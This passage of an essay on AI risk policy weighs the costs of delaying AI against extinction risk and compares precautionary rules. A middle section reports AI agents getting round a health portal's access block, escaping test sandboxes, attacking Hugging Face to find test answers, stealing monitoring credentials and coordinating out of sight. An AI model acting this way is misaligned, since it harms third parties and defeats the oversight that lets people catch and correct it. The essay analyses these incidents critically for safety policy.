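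Counting life-years instead of lives can make delay look less harmful, because many of the people who die in a given year are old. If AI cured their diseases without slowing ageing, they might live another ten years on average, whereas extinction would take about 40 years from the average person. The break-even reduction then falls by three-quarters, to about 0.19 points for *s* = 1 and 0.019 for *s* = 0.1. If AI could also halt ageing, a death from either delay or extinction would take away centuries of life, and the figure for *s* = 1 would return to about 0.75.

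Counting future generations lowers the break-even reduction because extinction would prevent their lives, while a short delay would only postpone their cures. Adding one generation the size of the present population doubles the loss from extinction and so halves the break-even reduction, to 0.375 points for *s* = 1.

### What growth and longer lives are worth

AI might also make people much richer. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how much extinction risk those gains could justify. In his first model, AI raises consumption per person by 10 per cent a year, about five times the usual American growth rate, but each year of use has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. Society chooses how long to run the AI and, if it survives, keeps the gains.

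Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as the extra 10 per cent of consumption is worth more than a 1 per cent chance of losing everything. That holds while people value a year of life at less than ten times their yearly consumption. Americans currently value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times their yearly consumption of $40,000. The ratio rises as they get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying.

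The answer then depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to people's wellbeing, the ratio reaches ten only after 40 years, when consumption has grown 55-fold and the total risk of extinction is one in three. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, society should stop using the AI after 4.5 years, with consumption up 57 per cent and a total risk of 4 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, society should not use the AI at all under either assumption. Jones calls these yearly risks "completely made up", so the results show how the answer depends on the assumptions and do not estimate how dangerous AI is.

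His second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk. Society either uses AI and faces a single chance of extinction, or never uses it. The table shows the highest chance that would be worth accepting.

| Value of each doubling of consumption | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the same as the last | 35% | 93% | 57% |
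| Half as much as the last | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| A quarter as much as the last | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Even infinite consumption justifies little risk in the lower two rows, because wellbeing there has an upper limit. In the middle row, the average American already has six-sevenths of the wellbeing that any amount of consumption could provide, and ordinary growth would provide part of the rest. Longer lives make a much bigger difference. Halving the death rate raises life expectancy in the model from 100 years to 200, and people who want to live longer can weigh those extra years directly against the chance of dying early.

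In the middle row, with infinite consumption, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if AI doesn't lengthen lives, but raises it from about 30 to 91 per cent if AI does. It rises because the alternative in this model is never to use AI, so every later generation would also miss out on longer lives. A short delay would do later generations very little harm, because most of them would be born after the cures had arrived.

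The cutoffs therefore don't determine whether to wait. Suppose the chance of extinction is 20 per cent. In the middle row, with longer lives, using AI is better than giving it up forever. But if a year of safety work would cut that chance to 18 per cent, waiting could be better still. Jones acknowledges that his analysis leaves this out. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, added pauses for safety work to the model. In 2025 he reported an error in his code, and the corrected version favours a pause for some input values.

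### Paying for safety instead of waiting

In a 2025 paper, Jones assumes that somebody will build advanced AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth about $100,000 per person. That is more than annual national income per head, about $85,000.

In his main example, AI has a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction after ten years. Half of that risk is removable, and spending an entire year's national income would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of national income every year for ten years, which lowers the chance of extinction from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. Counting one future generation raises the best level of spending to 29.5 per cent of national income.

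Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different inputs. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of national income, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, generally because the danger was small or money did little to reduce it. In the main example, no spending would be worthwhile if it were only one-fifth as effective. Nobody has good evidence of how effective the spending would be, so the average is a weak basis for a budget, but it shows that large sums could be worthwhile even without counting the benefits to people not yet born.

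In the same example, only half a percentage point of the danger is removable, so a year's delay would fail the break-even test at *s* = 1 even if it removed all of that half point. At *s* = 0.1, a delay of up to six years could pass. Unlike delay, spending doesn't make patients wait for cures, although a bill that large would cause some deaths by making people poorer.

### Why Bostrom gives two answers

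In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimated that every second of delay in settling the surrounding galaxies loses more than ten trillion possible human lives. He still concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. A delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of the possible future, while extinction loses all of it. He calculated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. At that rate, a year's delay would be justified if it lowered the risk by at least one ten-millionth of a percentage point.

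That figure excludes other threats that could destroy humanity during the wait. In Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), waiting makes sense only while it reduces the risk from AI faster than other risks accumulate. Suppose that war and pandemics have a 0.1 per cent chance of ending humanity each year, and that safe AI would remove that danger. To be worthwhile, a year's delay would then have to reduce the risk from AI by about 0.1 percentage points, a million times more than in Bostrom's calculation.

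In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) is far more willing to accept danger because he counts only people who already exist. They have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 years. If the only choice is to launch it now or never, launching raises average life expectancy unless the chance of killing everyone exceeds 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be one in three. He rejects Hunt and Yampolskiy's comparison of developing superintelligence to Russian roulette, and instead compares it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

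Bostrom had already explained this difference in 2003, when he wrote that anyone concerned only with existing people would have to balance the risk of a catastrophe against the risk that those people would die of old age first. In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he said that he would not endorse this standpoint all things considered. In his preface to the online version, he wrote that he had also planned to analyse the timing from the standpoint of minimizing existential risk, but that this "might never get done". The mathematician Olle Häggström still read the paper as a case for acceleration, and in *Full speed ahead* he calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. It is easy to read the 97 per cent figure that way, but like Jones's cutoffs, it doesn't establish whether to wait.

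Bostrom's timing model does deal with waiting. Let *d* be the yearly death rate before superintelligence and *e* the much lower rate after it, and let *k* be the rate at which safety work reduces the chance of catastrophe. People now alive gain from waiting until that chance has fallen to

(*d* − *e*)/(*d* + *k*).

Suppose the danger starts at 20 per cent and safety work removes a tenth of it each year. Bostrom sets *d* at 1 in 40, to match the 40 years that people have left. The formula then says to launch when the danger falls to about 19 per cent, which takes eight months. The best wait is also fairly short if safety work progresses very fast, because researchers soon finish most of it. If progress is very slow, it is best to launch at once, because waiting achieves so little, unless the danger is so high that it is best never to launch.

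But a death rate of 1 in 40 a year is too high for judging a short delay. It implies 200 million deaths a year, whereas Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million. With a rate of 0.75 per cent, the formula gives a threshold of about 6 per cent, and the best wait is about 11 years. The simple break-even rule gives a similar threshold of 7.5 per cent, since a tenth of that is 0.75 points. People now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, so the best wait is somewhat shorter than 11 years, but still much longer than eight months.

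Bostrom also concedes that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them immediately. Allowing for this reluctance lengthens the best delays. He advises developing AI quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, when researchers can test the actual system. That works only if the system is safe to test, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were not safe to test.

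### Doubtful cures and wasted time

The benefits in all these calculations are as conjectural as the danger, as they were in More's argument that AGI could cure ageing. A critic who dismisses a 5 per cent risk as speculation can't then assume that *s* is 1. Jones also points out that AI capable of transforming living standards is the kind most likely to threaten humanity, so a high *s* usually comes with a high risk. Delay looks worst when the benefits are enormous and the danger is negligible, but that combination is unlikely.

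Bostrom doubts that systems just short of AGI would reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments need clinical trials and then have to spread around the world. A delay in AI can still do harm. If a drug takes ten years to get from the laboratory to patients, discovering it a year later means they get it a year later. But if trials and hospitals can't keep up with the discoveries, treatments will have to wait anyway, and a year's delay in AI will hold them up by less than a year.

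A narrow rule need not delay medical uses. Researchers already use AI for protein folding and drug discovery, and a limit on the most powerful general-purpose models could exempt these tools. So *s* should count only the deaths that the delayed systems would have prevented. Suppose AI of all kinds could prevent half of all deaths, and tools outside the rule could prevent four-fifths of those deaths. Then *s* is 0.1, and the break-even reduction falls from 0.375 points to 0.075.

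Bostrom accepts that medical breakthroughs might come from specialized AI or without AI, and that people could then reasonably wait much longer for superintelligence. He estimates that if a treatment cut age-related decline by 90 per cent, a 50-year wait would carry a lower risk of death than a ten-year wait does now. Opponents of a narrow rule can reply that general-purpose models may speed up every kind of research, and that nobody knows which cures will need them. Exempting medical research could help, but any danger from the exempted models would remain.

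Delay is worthwhile only if somebody uses the time to reduce the danger. If the researchers who would have improved the models spend the year waiting for permission to resume, people die during the delay without any gain in safety. It is uncertain how much a year of work would improve safety, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) is about that uncertainty. A pause could even increase the danger. In some of the failures Bostrom lists, work moves to less careful countries or military programmes. In another, chips and algorithms keep improving, so AI advances explosively once the pause ends.

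He finds it more attractive for a leading developer to pause and use its lead over competitors to take extra precautions. No government has to enforce such a pause, and it ends when a rival catches up. But he estimates that current leads are only a few months. A longer pause would require developers or governments to agree, and its supporters would have to say what safety work they expected it to allow.

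### Crawford on the cost of slow progress

Jason Crawford, a leading writer in the progress movement, which promotes science, technology and economic growth, objects that people worried about extinction give too little weight to lesser losses. In *Help me find the crux between EA/XR and Progress Studies* (2021), he asked whether they would consider any sacrifice too great if it reduced existential risk. If faster progress could end poverty a century earlier, he argued, failing to speed up would itself be a global catastrophe, or close to one. Accepting that loss to reduce existential risk slightly seemed to him like Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous loss outweighs everything else.

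The objection is strong against Bostrom's 2003 argument, which treats a one-percentage-point reduction in the chance of extinction as worth a delay of 10 million years. At that rate, a century's delay would be worth it for a reduction of a hundred-thousandth of a point. The break-even calculation requires a far larger reduction. At *s* = 0.1 and the present death rate, a century's delay would mean 600 million lives lost, and it would have to lower the chance of extinction by 7.5 points to break even, without counting the hardship of those who survived in poverty. A delay of a year or two would need a much smaller reduction, and even a 1 per cent chance of extinction is too large to count as Pascal's mugging.

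Shulman and Thornley partly agree with Crawford. They write that a prominent argument from future generations "overshoots", because it implies that humanity should reduce existential risk even if people now alive had to make extreme sacrifices. They argue that democratic governments can't base policy on it. But they also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes. Crawford's objection doesn't apply to that argument, since it already counts what the present generation would give up.

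Crawford gives another reason to fear delay in *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!*, a dialogue with Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine Asterisk. He describes progress as fragile. Most inventive periods in history were short, and he sees signs that the present one has slowed. If he is right, a one-year pause could delay progress by much more than a year. Suppose the pause has a 10 per cent chance of lasting 50 years, because the public turns against AI or the pause becomes permanent in practice. The expected delay is then about six years. To be justified, the pause has to reduce the danger about six times as much as one that was certain to end after a year. But a serious AI accident could also turn the public against the technology, so a precaution that prevented one might protect progress.

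Collier replies that societies can choose which technologies to speed up as well as how fast to go. They could put more effort into vaccines, for example, and less into tools for making biological weapons. Crawford agrees in principle but thinks it is often hard to know in advance which technologies will do more good than harm. Without detailed plans, he says, the idea easily turns into general calls to slow down or stop.

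They also disagree about whether anyone can estimate the danger. Crawford says that people in the progress movement tend to refuse to give a probability of AI catastrophe because there are too many unknowns. Collier answers that the arguments about AI concern existing technology and the next few decades, not the remote future. Refusing to give a probability also weakens the case against delay, because nobody can then show that a pause would cause more deaths than it prevented.

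Crawford wants developers to test models thoroughly before release, monitor them afterwards and plan for dangerous capabilities, but he opposes requiring licences for chips or training runs, or agency approval for each system. Even the testing he supports could delay a release. If the testing took a month and *s* were 0.1, it would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 1 in 16,000 to make up for the delay.

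## Whether AI failures can be detected, contained and reversed

In a draft essay, *Towards a philosophy of safety*, Crawford argued that people had made technology safer mostly by reacting to accidents, and that they would have to anticipate more dangers as technology grew more powerful. Thierer replied online by recommending Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety*, whose framework he planned to apply to AI, and quoted its criticism of trial without error. Crawford largely agreed, but wrote that with catastrophic risks "you can't afford to have an error", and that nobody could learn or recover from an existential one.

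Crawford's objection is decisive for a failure that kills everyone. But many smaller failures might come before it, and people could learn from those. Whether trial and error can make AI safer therefore depends on whether people notice the smaller failures in time and can stop them and repair the damage. Several incidents in 2026 provide evidence on these points.

### Where trial and error breaks down

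Morone and Woodhouse (1988), in *Averting Catastrophe*, asked why toxic chemicals, nuclear power and other risky technologies had caused no catastrophe in the United States despite some close calls. The two political scientists published their book in the same year as *Searching for Safety* and thanked Wildavsky for his encouragement. Like him, they thought that people could not solve complex problems without making mistakes and correcting them. But they named four conditions that make waiting for mistakes a poor strategy:

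- The error affects a very large area, possibly the whole world.
- The damage is partly or wholly irreversible, as when a species that others feed on dies out.
- The error takes a long time to show. Persuasive evidence against the pesticide DDT took about 25 years to accumulate.
- There are too many possible sources of error to watch. Americans were using more than 60,000 commercial chemicals when the book appeared.

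Wildavsky's caveat about backups adds a fifth condition, that several parts of a system fail together for the same reason.

An AI error can easily affect many people. Selling thalidomide in 46 countries required making and shipping pills, but an AI company can replace the model behind a popular chatbot for all its users within a day. Most such errors do little harm, and the company can usually restore the old model just as quickly. Widespread errors are dangerous mainly when one of the other conditions also holds.

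### A breach that nobody noticed for weeks

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent (an AI model that carries out tasks with software tools) was researching public spending on medicines in Australia. The statistics website of Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme, blocked it from some of the information, and the agent found a way round the block, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent opened both public and non-public files (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

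OpenAI told the Australian government about the breach on 10 September, twelve weeks after it happened. The government had not discovered it, and its investigation will examine why its systems missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

The damage was small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". Twelve weeks is also quick compared with the 25 years for DDT, but DDT remained the same chemical while the evidence accumulated. AI companies release new models every few months, so by the time anyone learns of a fault, developers may have carried it into a more capable model.

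OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing its models' behaviour after a much more conspicuous failure, the July attack on Hugging Face. Without that attack, the discovery might have taken far longer. If companies find less visible failures mainly by searching for them after an obvious one, a year with few reported incidents may have been safe, or companies may not have looked for failures.

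Unlike a breach, bad advice from a model may leave no traces for investigators, because a patient who gets worse may never learn that the doctor relied on it. Such harm could continue for years, much as it did with DDT.

### Nine days to trace an attack

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test of hacking ability, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what the agents could do. OpenAI's technical report on the incident (2026) describes how they escaped from the isolated computers meant to hold them, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July to look for answers to the test. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of its software.

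Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring picked up suspicious activity only on 19 July, and the next day the company traced the attack to its own agents and began to contain them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) notes that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

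The harm from detecting an AI failure late depends on how the failure grows. An error that does the same damage every day does nine times as much in nine days as in one. If the damage doubles every day, as it might with a program that copies itself, it is 512 times as large after nine days as at the start. An official used to accidents that do steady damage could badly underestimate the value of detecting an AI failure a few days earlier.

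OpenAI had several warnings before the Hugging Face breach. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and others reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July, the agents overloaded their messaging system. OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it had found and restarted the tests on 7 July, but by the next day agents had found another way onto the internet.

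That sequence is a problem for Wildavsky's comparison with machines. Unlike a bridge, a capable agent trying to finish a task may look for another weak point after engineers fix one, so repairing each fault as it appears can leave the danger largely unchanged.

Removing the cause should work better. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the behaviour partly to training that had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating, and partly to test tasks that none of the company's models had ever solved. These made up 198 of the 898 test tasks, but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. A developer can remove impossible tasks, or reward an agent for admitting that it is stuck, without knowing which weakness the next agent would have found.

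The agents were also too numerous for people to watch. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack, and METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI is now using more computing power for automatic monitors that read its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. Chemical regulators faced a similar problem and set priorities. Morone and Woodhouse describe how the EPA singled out chemicals by production volume, the number of people exposed and resemblance to known carcinogens. Laws that select AI models by the computing power used in training apply a similar rough filter, which would catch most of the strongest models but miss a weaker one with access to a power grid.

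### Models that nobody can recall

OpenAI could end the July incident because it controlled the model that did most of the damage. It stopped the tests and locked away the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run the model. A company that publishes its weights gives up this option because it cannot delete the copies that people around the world download. Users can also retrain the model to remove many of its safeguards.

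Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, but the harm that follows can sometimes be reversed. If a published model turns out to write unreliable software, users can move to a better one. But if it can help people attack computer networks, those who want it for that purpose have no reason to give it up. The remaining remedy is to protect the targets, for example by using the same model to find their weaknesses first. Governments and companies may need to do this soon in any case, since OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to match the abilities of its July agents.

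A developer can first offer a model only through its own servers and see how people misuse it before deciding whether to publish its weights. This disadvantages researchers and small companies, who have to wait for a model they could have studied and adapted, and customers who don't want to send their data to the developer.

### When the backups fail together

Suppose two safeguards each fail in 1 attack out of 100. If the failures are unrelated, both safeguards fail in 1 attack out of 10,000. If the same weakness disables both, they both fail in 1 attack out of 100, and the second safeguard adds no protection.

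OpenAI's safeguards in July were not independent enough. The agents also broke into the company's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to its security monitoring tool, Axios reports. A monitor is an unreliable backup if the agents it watches can access it. OpenAI concluded in its technical report that the controls for preventing, detecting and limiting an attack must be independent of one another. Using AI models to monitor AI agents raises the same problem, because models trained in similar ways may have the same blind spots.

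Dependence on a few models could spread the problem across an economy. If hospitals, banks and government offices all use the same model, one fault can affect all of them on the same day, and their backup suppliers may use that model too. Having several developers helps less if they make the same mistakes. In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had hacked real systems during testing. Wildavsky's rule of sacrifice works only if the remaining parts differ enough from those lost to survive.

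### Lessons or warnings

An admirer of Wildavsky could regard these incidents as successful trial and error. As far as anyone knows, they injured nobody, and they prompted changes. OpenAI delayed training runs, isolated its tests more strictly and published an account that its competitors can learn from. Australia is reviewing how it handles AI incidents, and the minister responsible for the Medicare site wants its data moved to a newer, better-protected site. Banning such tests until someone had proved them safe would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI might then have discovered the faults in its training much later, in a more powerful model.

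OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", and the same facts support this view. The barriers meant to hold the agents had already failed, so the damage stayed limited largely because the agents were looking for test answers. Agents with a more harmful aim could have done more damage in the same nine days. The reforms did not end the problem. On 20 September, an agent in another training run got past OpenAI's restrictions on internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported that month.

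Learning from small errors protects people from a large one only if the two have similar causes and developers apply the lesson before the large one happens. The July attack suggests that the causes are similar, because agents escaped their limits while nobody noticed, which is what safety researchers fear in a catastrophe. Developers who prevent small escapes are therefore working on the right problem. The attack gives much less reason to expect that they will learn in time, because people inside OpenAI had seen signs of trouble six weeks earlier.

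Morone and Woodhouse found that learning from experience was the least developed of the strategies they studied, since regulators usually waited for errors instead of preparing to notice them. Preparing for this test would have meant deciding beforehand which alarms must stop it. Outsiders also need access to the evidence. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the warnings in May and June and the agents' later break-in at OpenAI itself.

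### The argument for resilience and its critics

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known recent case for handling AI through resilience. They compare AI with electricity, which took decades to change how factories worked, and expect organisations to adopt AI slowly wherever mistakes are dangerous. That would give people time to notice and correct errors. Their idea of resilience is broader than Wildavsky's because it includes preparing before any harm occurs, such as by collecting incident reports, protecting whistleblowers and strengthening defences against cyberattacks.

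Narayanan and Kapoor oppose limiting powerful models to a few trusted developers. They argue that governments would struggle to enforce such a limit and that it would leave everyone dependent on the same few models, so attackers could exploit a single flaw everywhere. This is a good argument for having a variety of independent models, but publishing weights to increase that variety makes it impossible to withdraw a dangerous model. A government could partly preserve both variety and the ability to withdraw models by encouraging competition among developers who keep their most dangerous models on their own servers, provided the models really differ.

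Scott Alexander and members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that AI was spreading and improving too fast for this comparison with older technologies to hold. The Hugging Face attack shows another weakness in the argument from slow adoption, because the agents escaped during a developer's own test and the model mainly responsible had no customers. A hospital that is slow to adopt AI can still be attacked by a model it has never used.

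Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that Hugging Face announced the breach before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. Hugging Face's defences worked faster than OpenAI's detection, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to strengthen the targets of attacks. But the Australian government failed to notice the Medicare breach, which shows how uneven such defences are.

Nielsen's *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) describes a more general limit to resilience. Nielsen believes scientists may one day discover "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions that would let a small group do catastrophic damage. Better defences could make some of them harmless, just as a germ that devastates one population may do little to an immune one. But he thinks others might be almost impossible to defend against, so the only protection would be to stop developing the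 technology that leads to them. He expects AI that far surpasses humans to speed up these discoveries.

Nielsen presents this as his opinion and does not argue for it in detail, so it is weak evidence that there are recipes that can't be defended against. But it does show that a policy of pure resilience works only if a defence is available in time for every catastrophic danger AI makes possible. Someone who doubts that one will be can still support most of what Narayanan and Kapoor propose, since incident reports and better defences are useful either way. The disagreement is over whether to restrict some models as well.

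### How biologists relaxed their own rules

Morone and Woodhouse found that American regulators had often taken a middle course between imposing a ban and waiting for disaster. They had used parts of a strategy with five elements: guarding against the worst outcomes, erring on the side of caution, testing the risks deliberately, setting priorities and learning from experience. Regulators who follow the whole strategy start with strict limits, then tighten or relax them as they learn more. The regulation of recombinant DNA research, in which scientists splice genes from one organism into another, came closest to this.

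In 1971, the biochemist Paul Berg proposed putting DNA from a virus that can cause tumours in animals into a common human gut bacterium. Some colleagues feared that a laboratory worker might become infected and start an epidemic of an unknown disease, and Berg cancelled the experiment. In 1974, a committee of the National Academy of Sciences asked scientists to put off the experiments that seemed most hazardous, and they did so voluntarily. Scientists at an international conference at Asilomar, California, drew up safety guidelines in February 1975.

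The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund medical research in the United States, turned these into formal guidelines in June 1976. The NIH prohibited six types of experiment and sorted the others by hazard. The riskiest permitted work required specially sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, so that an accident would be contained even if the laboratory's barriers failed. OpenAI's safeguards were not independent of each other in this way.

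The limits were precautionary, since no experiment had harmed anyone when they took effect, and testing then allowed the NIH to loosen them. In one set of studies, volunteers swallowed up to ten billion of the weakened bacteria, all of which died within a few days. Researchers also tested the stools of 64 laboratory workers over two years and never found the bacteria. In a worst-case experiment, scientists put a virus's DNA into the bacteria and gave them to mice. Only one of 13 combinations caused illness, and it did so much less often than the virus itself would have. The NIH relaxed the guidelines four times between 1978 and 1982, by which time no category of experiment was prohibited.

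Some scientists thought this was too fast. They pointed out that the one combination that made mice ill had spread the disease by a route that would not have existed without gene splicing. Critics also suspected the experts' motives, because the NIH was funding the research it regulated and biologists wanted to be free of the rules. Morone and Woodhouse accepted that self-interest may have played a part but doubted that it explained the outcome. The Atomic Energy Commission had the same conflict of interest over nuclear power, yet scientists went on arguing about reactors for years.

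Even Crawford, who opposes bans on broad areas of research, cites Asilomar as a case where a temporary halt made sense. The halt had a definite purpose, to work out safety procedures, and researchers could tell when they had achieved it.

Rules for nuclear power became stricter over the same period. Morone and Woodhouse attribute the difference to the hazards themselves. Biologists could contain an accident and test the worst case in a laboratory, but engineers could no longer guarantee that a meltdown in a large reactor would be contained. Deliberately causing a meltdown would also have taught them little, since the next one might unfold differently.

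The risks of AI are easier to test than the risk of a reactor meltdown, but harder to test than those of a gut bacterium. Developers can test whether a model can break into a computer, but such a test caused the July accident. Some of the agents also reasoned about how the test would be marked, and a model that can do this may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. The biologists also used the same strain for years, so evidence about its safety accumulated. Evidence that one AI model is safe applies less to its successor, which may have new abilities.

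### Capability thresholds and staged release

Leading AI developers have adopted parts of the mixed strategy in their own safety frameworks. Under a capability threshold, a company commits to stronger precautions once a model can do something dangerous. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and OpenAI must then have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. OpenAI also needs safeguards during development if a model reaches Critical, meaning it could create unprecedented ways of causing severe harm.

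In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and it paused internal work that did not meet stricter controls, Reuters reported. This was the kind of caution Morone and Woodhouse recommended, because the company acted before it was sure. OpenAI combined this caution with a staged release, in which a few users get access before everyone else. In September, it confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra*, began the release with a limited group of organisations and restricted the full hacking abilities to a small number of testers.

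Staged release is closer than a threshold to what the biologists did, since users get more freedom as evidence accumulates and the company can still withdraw the model. But it comes too late to prevent a failure like the Hugging Face attack, which happened during testing and mainly involved a model that OpenAI never intended to release. A threshold can protect people at that stage only if it applies during development and the company recognises in time that a model has crossed it. A rule that begins at the Critical level also doesn't cover models below that level, which may still be able to escape from a poorly secured test.

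The NIH could relax its limits over time because experiments showed that the danger was smaller than scientists had feared. AI thresholds mostly add precautions as models become more capable, so developers' costs rise just as their products become more valuable. It therefore matters who can change the rules. The NIH set the same limits for all the researchers it funded, while each AI developer writes its own framework and can revise it when competitors catch up.

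In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The change has a reasonable justification, since a company that pauses alone may let a less careful one take the lead. But it removes the commitment when competition is closest, which is when developers are most tempted to cut testing short.

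## Decision rules for harms that cannot be undone

When OpenAI tightened its controls on GPT-6 Astra in August 2026, it did not know whether the model had reached the Critical level or how likely a disaster was. Multiplying a loss by its probability is of little use when there is no sound estimate of that probability. Many critics of precaution would tell officials to wait for better evidence. Sunstein argued that strong precaution forbids every option, but since 2005 he has defended a narrow form of precaution for catastrophes.

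### Sunstein's exception for catastrophe

In "Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle," a chapter of *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein (2005) proposed an Anti-Catastrophe Principle for catastrophic risks to which people cannot assign a probability. He wrote that regulators facing such a risk may do best to follow maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. His main example was global warming.

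A year later, in a law review article called "Irreversible and Catastrophic", he split the idea into two principles. When a harm is irreversible and poorly understood, a government should pay to keep open the option of preventing it later. When a harm is catastrophic, the government should take special precautions against the worst case. The probabilities may be unknown, and even when they are known, people often underestimate the expected loss from an unlikely catastrophe. Politicians also put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits only in the distant future.

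By 2020, Sunstein sounded much less keen on the maximin rule. *Maximin* (Sunstein, 2020) called it "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, because it would probably make people worse off. But the paper also lists four conditions under which the rule is attractive: the worst case is very bad and fairly likely; the worst case is very unlikely but so bad that its expected loss is still large; officials cannot assign probabilities; or the probabilities have "fat tails", meaning that extreme outcomes are more common than usual.

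Under the first two conditions, ordinary cost-benefit analysis already favours eliminating the worst case, so maximin adds nothing. The third condition restates the Anti-Catastrophe Principle, so Sunstein had changed his emphasis more than his position.

Epidemic death tolls have fat tails, because the worst epidemics kill thousands of times as many people as a typical one, whereas human height has thin tails, since nobody is three times as tall as the average. Suppose the yearly chance of an accident that kills at least 1,000 people is 1 in 100, and the chance halves each time the death toll doubles. The yearly chance of an accident that kills at least a billion is then about 1 in 100 million. Yet accidents that kill between one and two billion people add as much to the expected number of deaths as those that kill between 1,000 and 2,000, so an analyst who ignored them because they are rare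 would leave out a large part of the danger.

### What maximin gives up

Critics of maximin usually object that it ignores what people forgo. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, imagines a technology that would bring $2 billion a year in net benefits at best and lose $10 million a year at worst. A ban would prevent both the gain and the loss. If nobody can assign probabilities, a regulator following maximin would choose the ban, even if the best case were worth $2 trillion.

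The philosopher John Rawls, who used maximin in his theory of justice, thought it was suitable only when the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcome of the other options. In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned these conditions into a precautionary principle. In his example, one option brings either $100 or a bullet, and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Without knowing the probabilities, most people would give up the chance of an extra $50 to avoid the risk of being shot. Gardiner added that the threat must be realistic.

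Of Rawls's conditions for using maximin, the hardest to meet in AI policy is that people care little about the gains they might give up. An AI catastrophe would be unacceptable, and we lack reliable probabilities for it. But most people care about cures for major diseases, and a permanent ban on advanced AI might give those up for good. A delay of a few months would give up much less, so it fits Rawls's conditions better. Whether maximin is reasonable therefore depends on the precaution as well as the danger.

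Sunstein considers the objection that this condition makes the argument trivial, since a society should obviously remove a possible catastrophe if doing so requires almost no sacrifice. For the harder cases, where precaution requires a large sacrifice, he suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes and how much people would lose by avoiding it. Officials can often answer both questions roughly without knowing any probabilities. If one option ranges from −5 to 10 and another from −6 to 15, officials following maximin would choose the first. That is sensible if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, but not if people would hardly notice it.

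Maximin cannot decide between two options whose worst outcomes are equally bad. Suppose the worst result of building advanced AI is human extinction, and the worst result of not building it is extinction by an engineered virus that AI would have helped to stop. Maximin ranks the two options equally, even if one is much more likely to end in extinction. An official who wants to break the tie has to make some judgement about likelihood, which maximin was supposed to make unnecessary.

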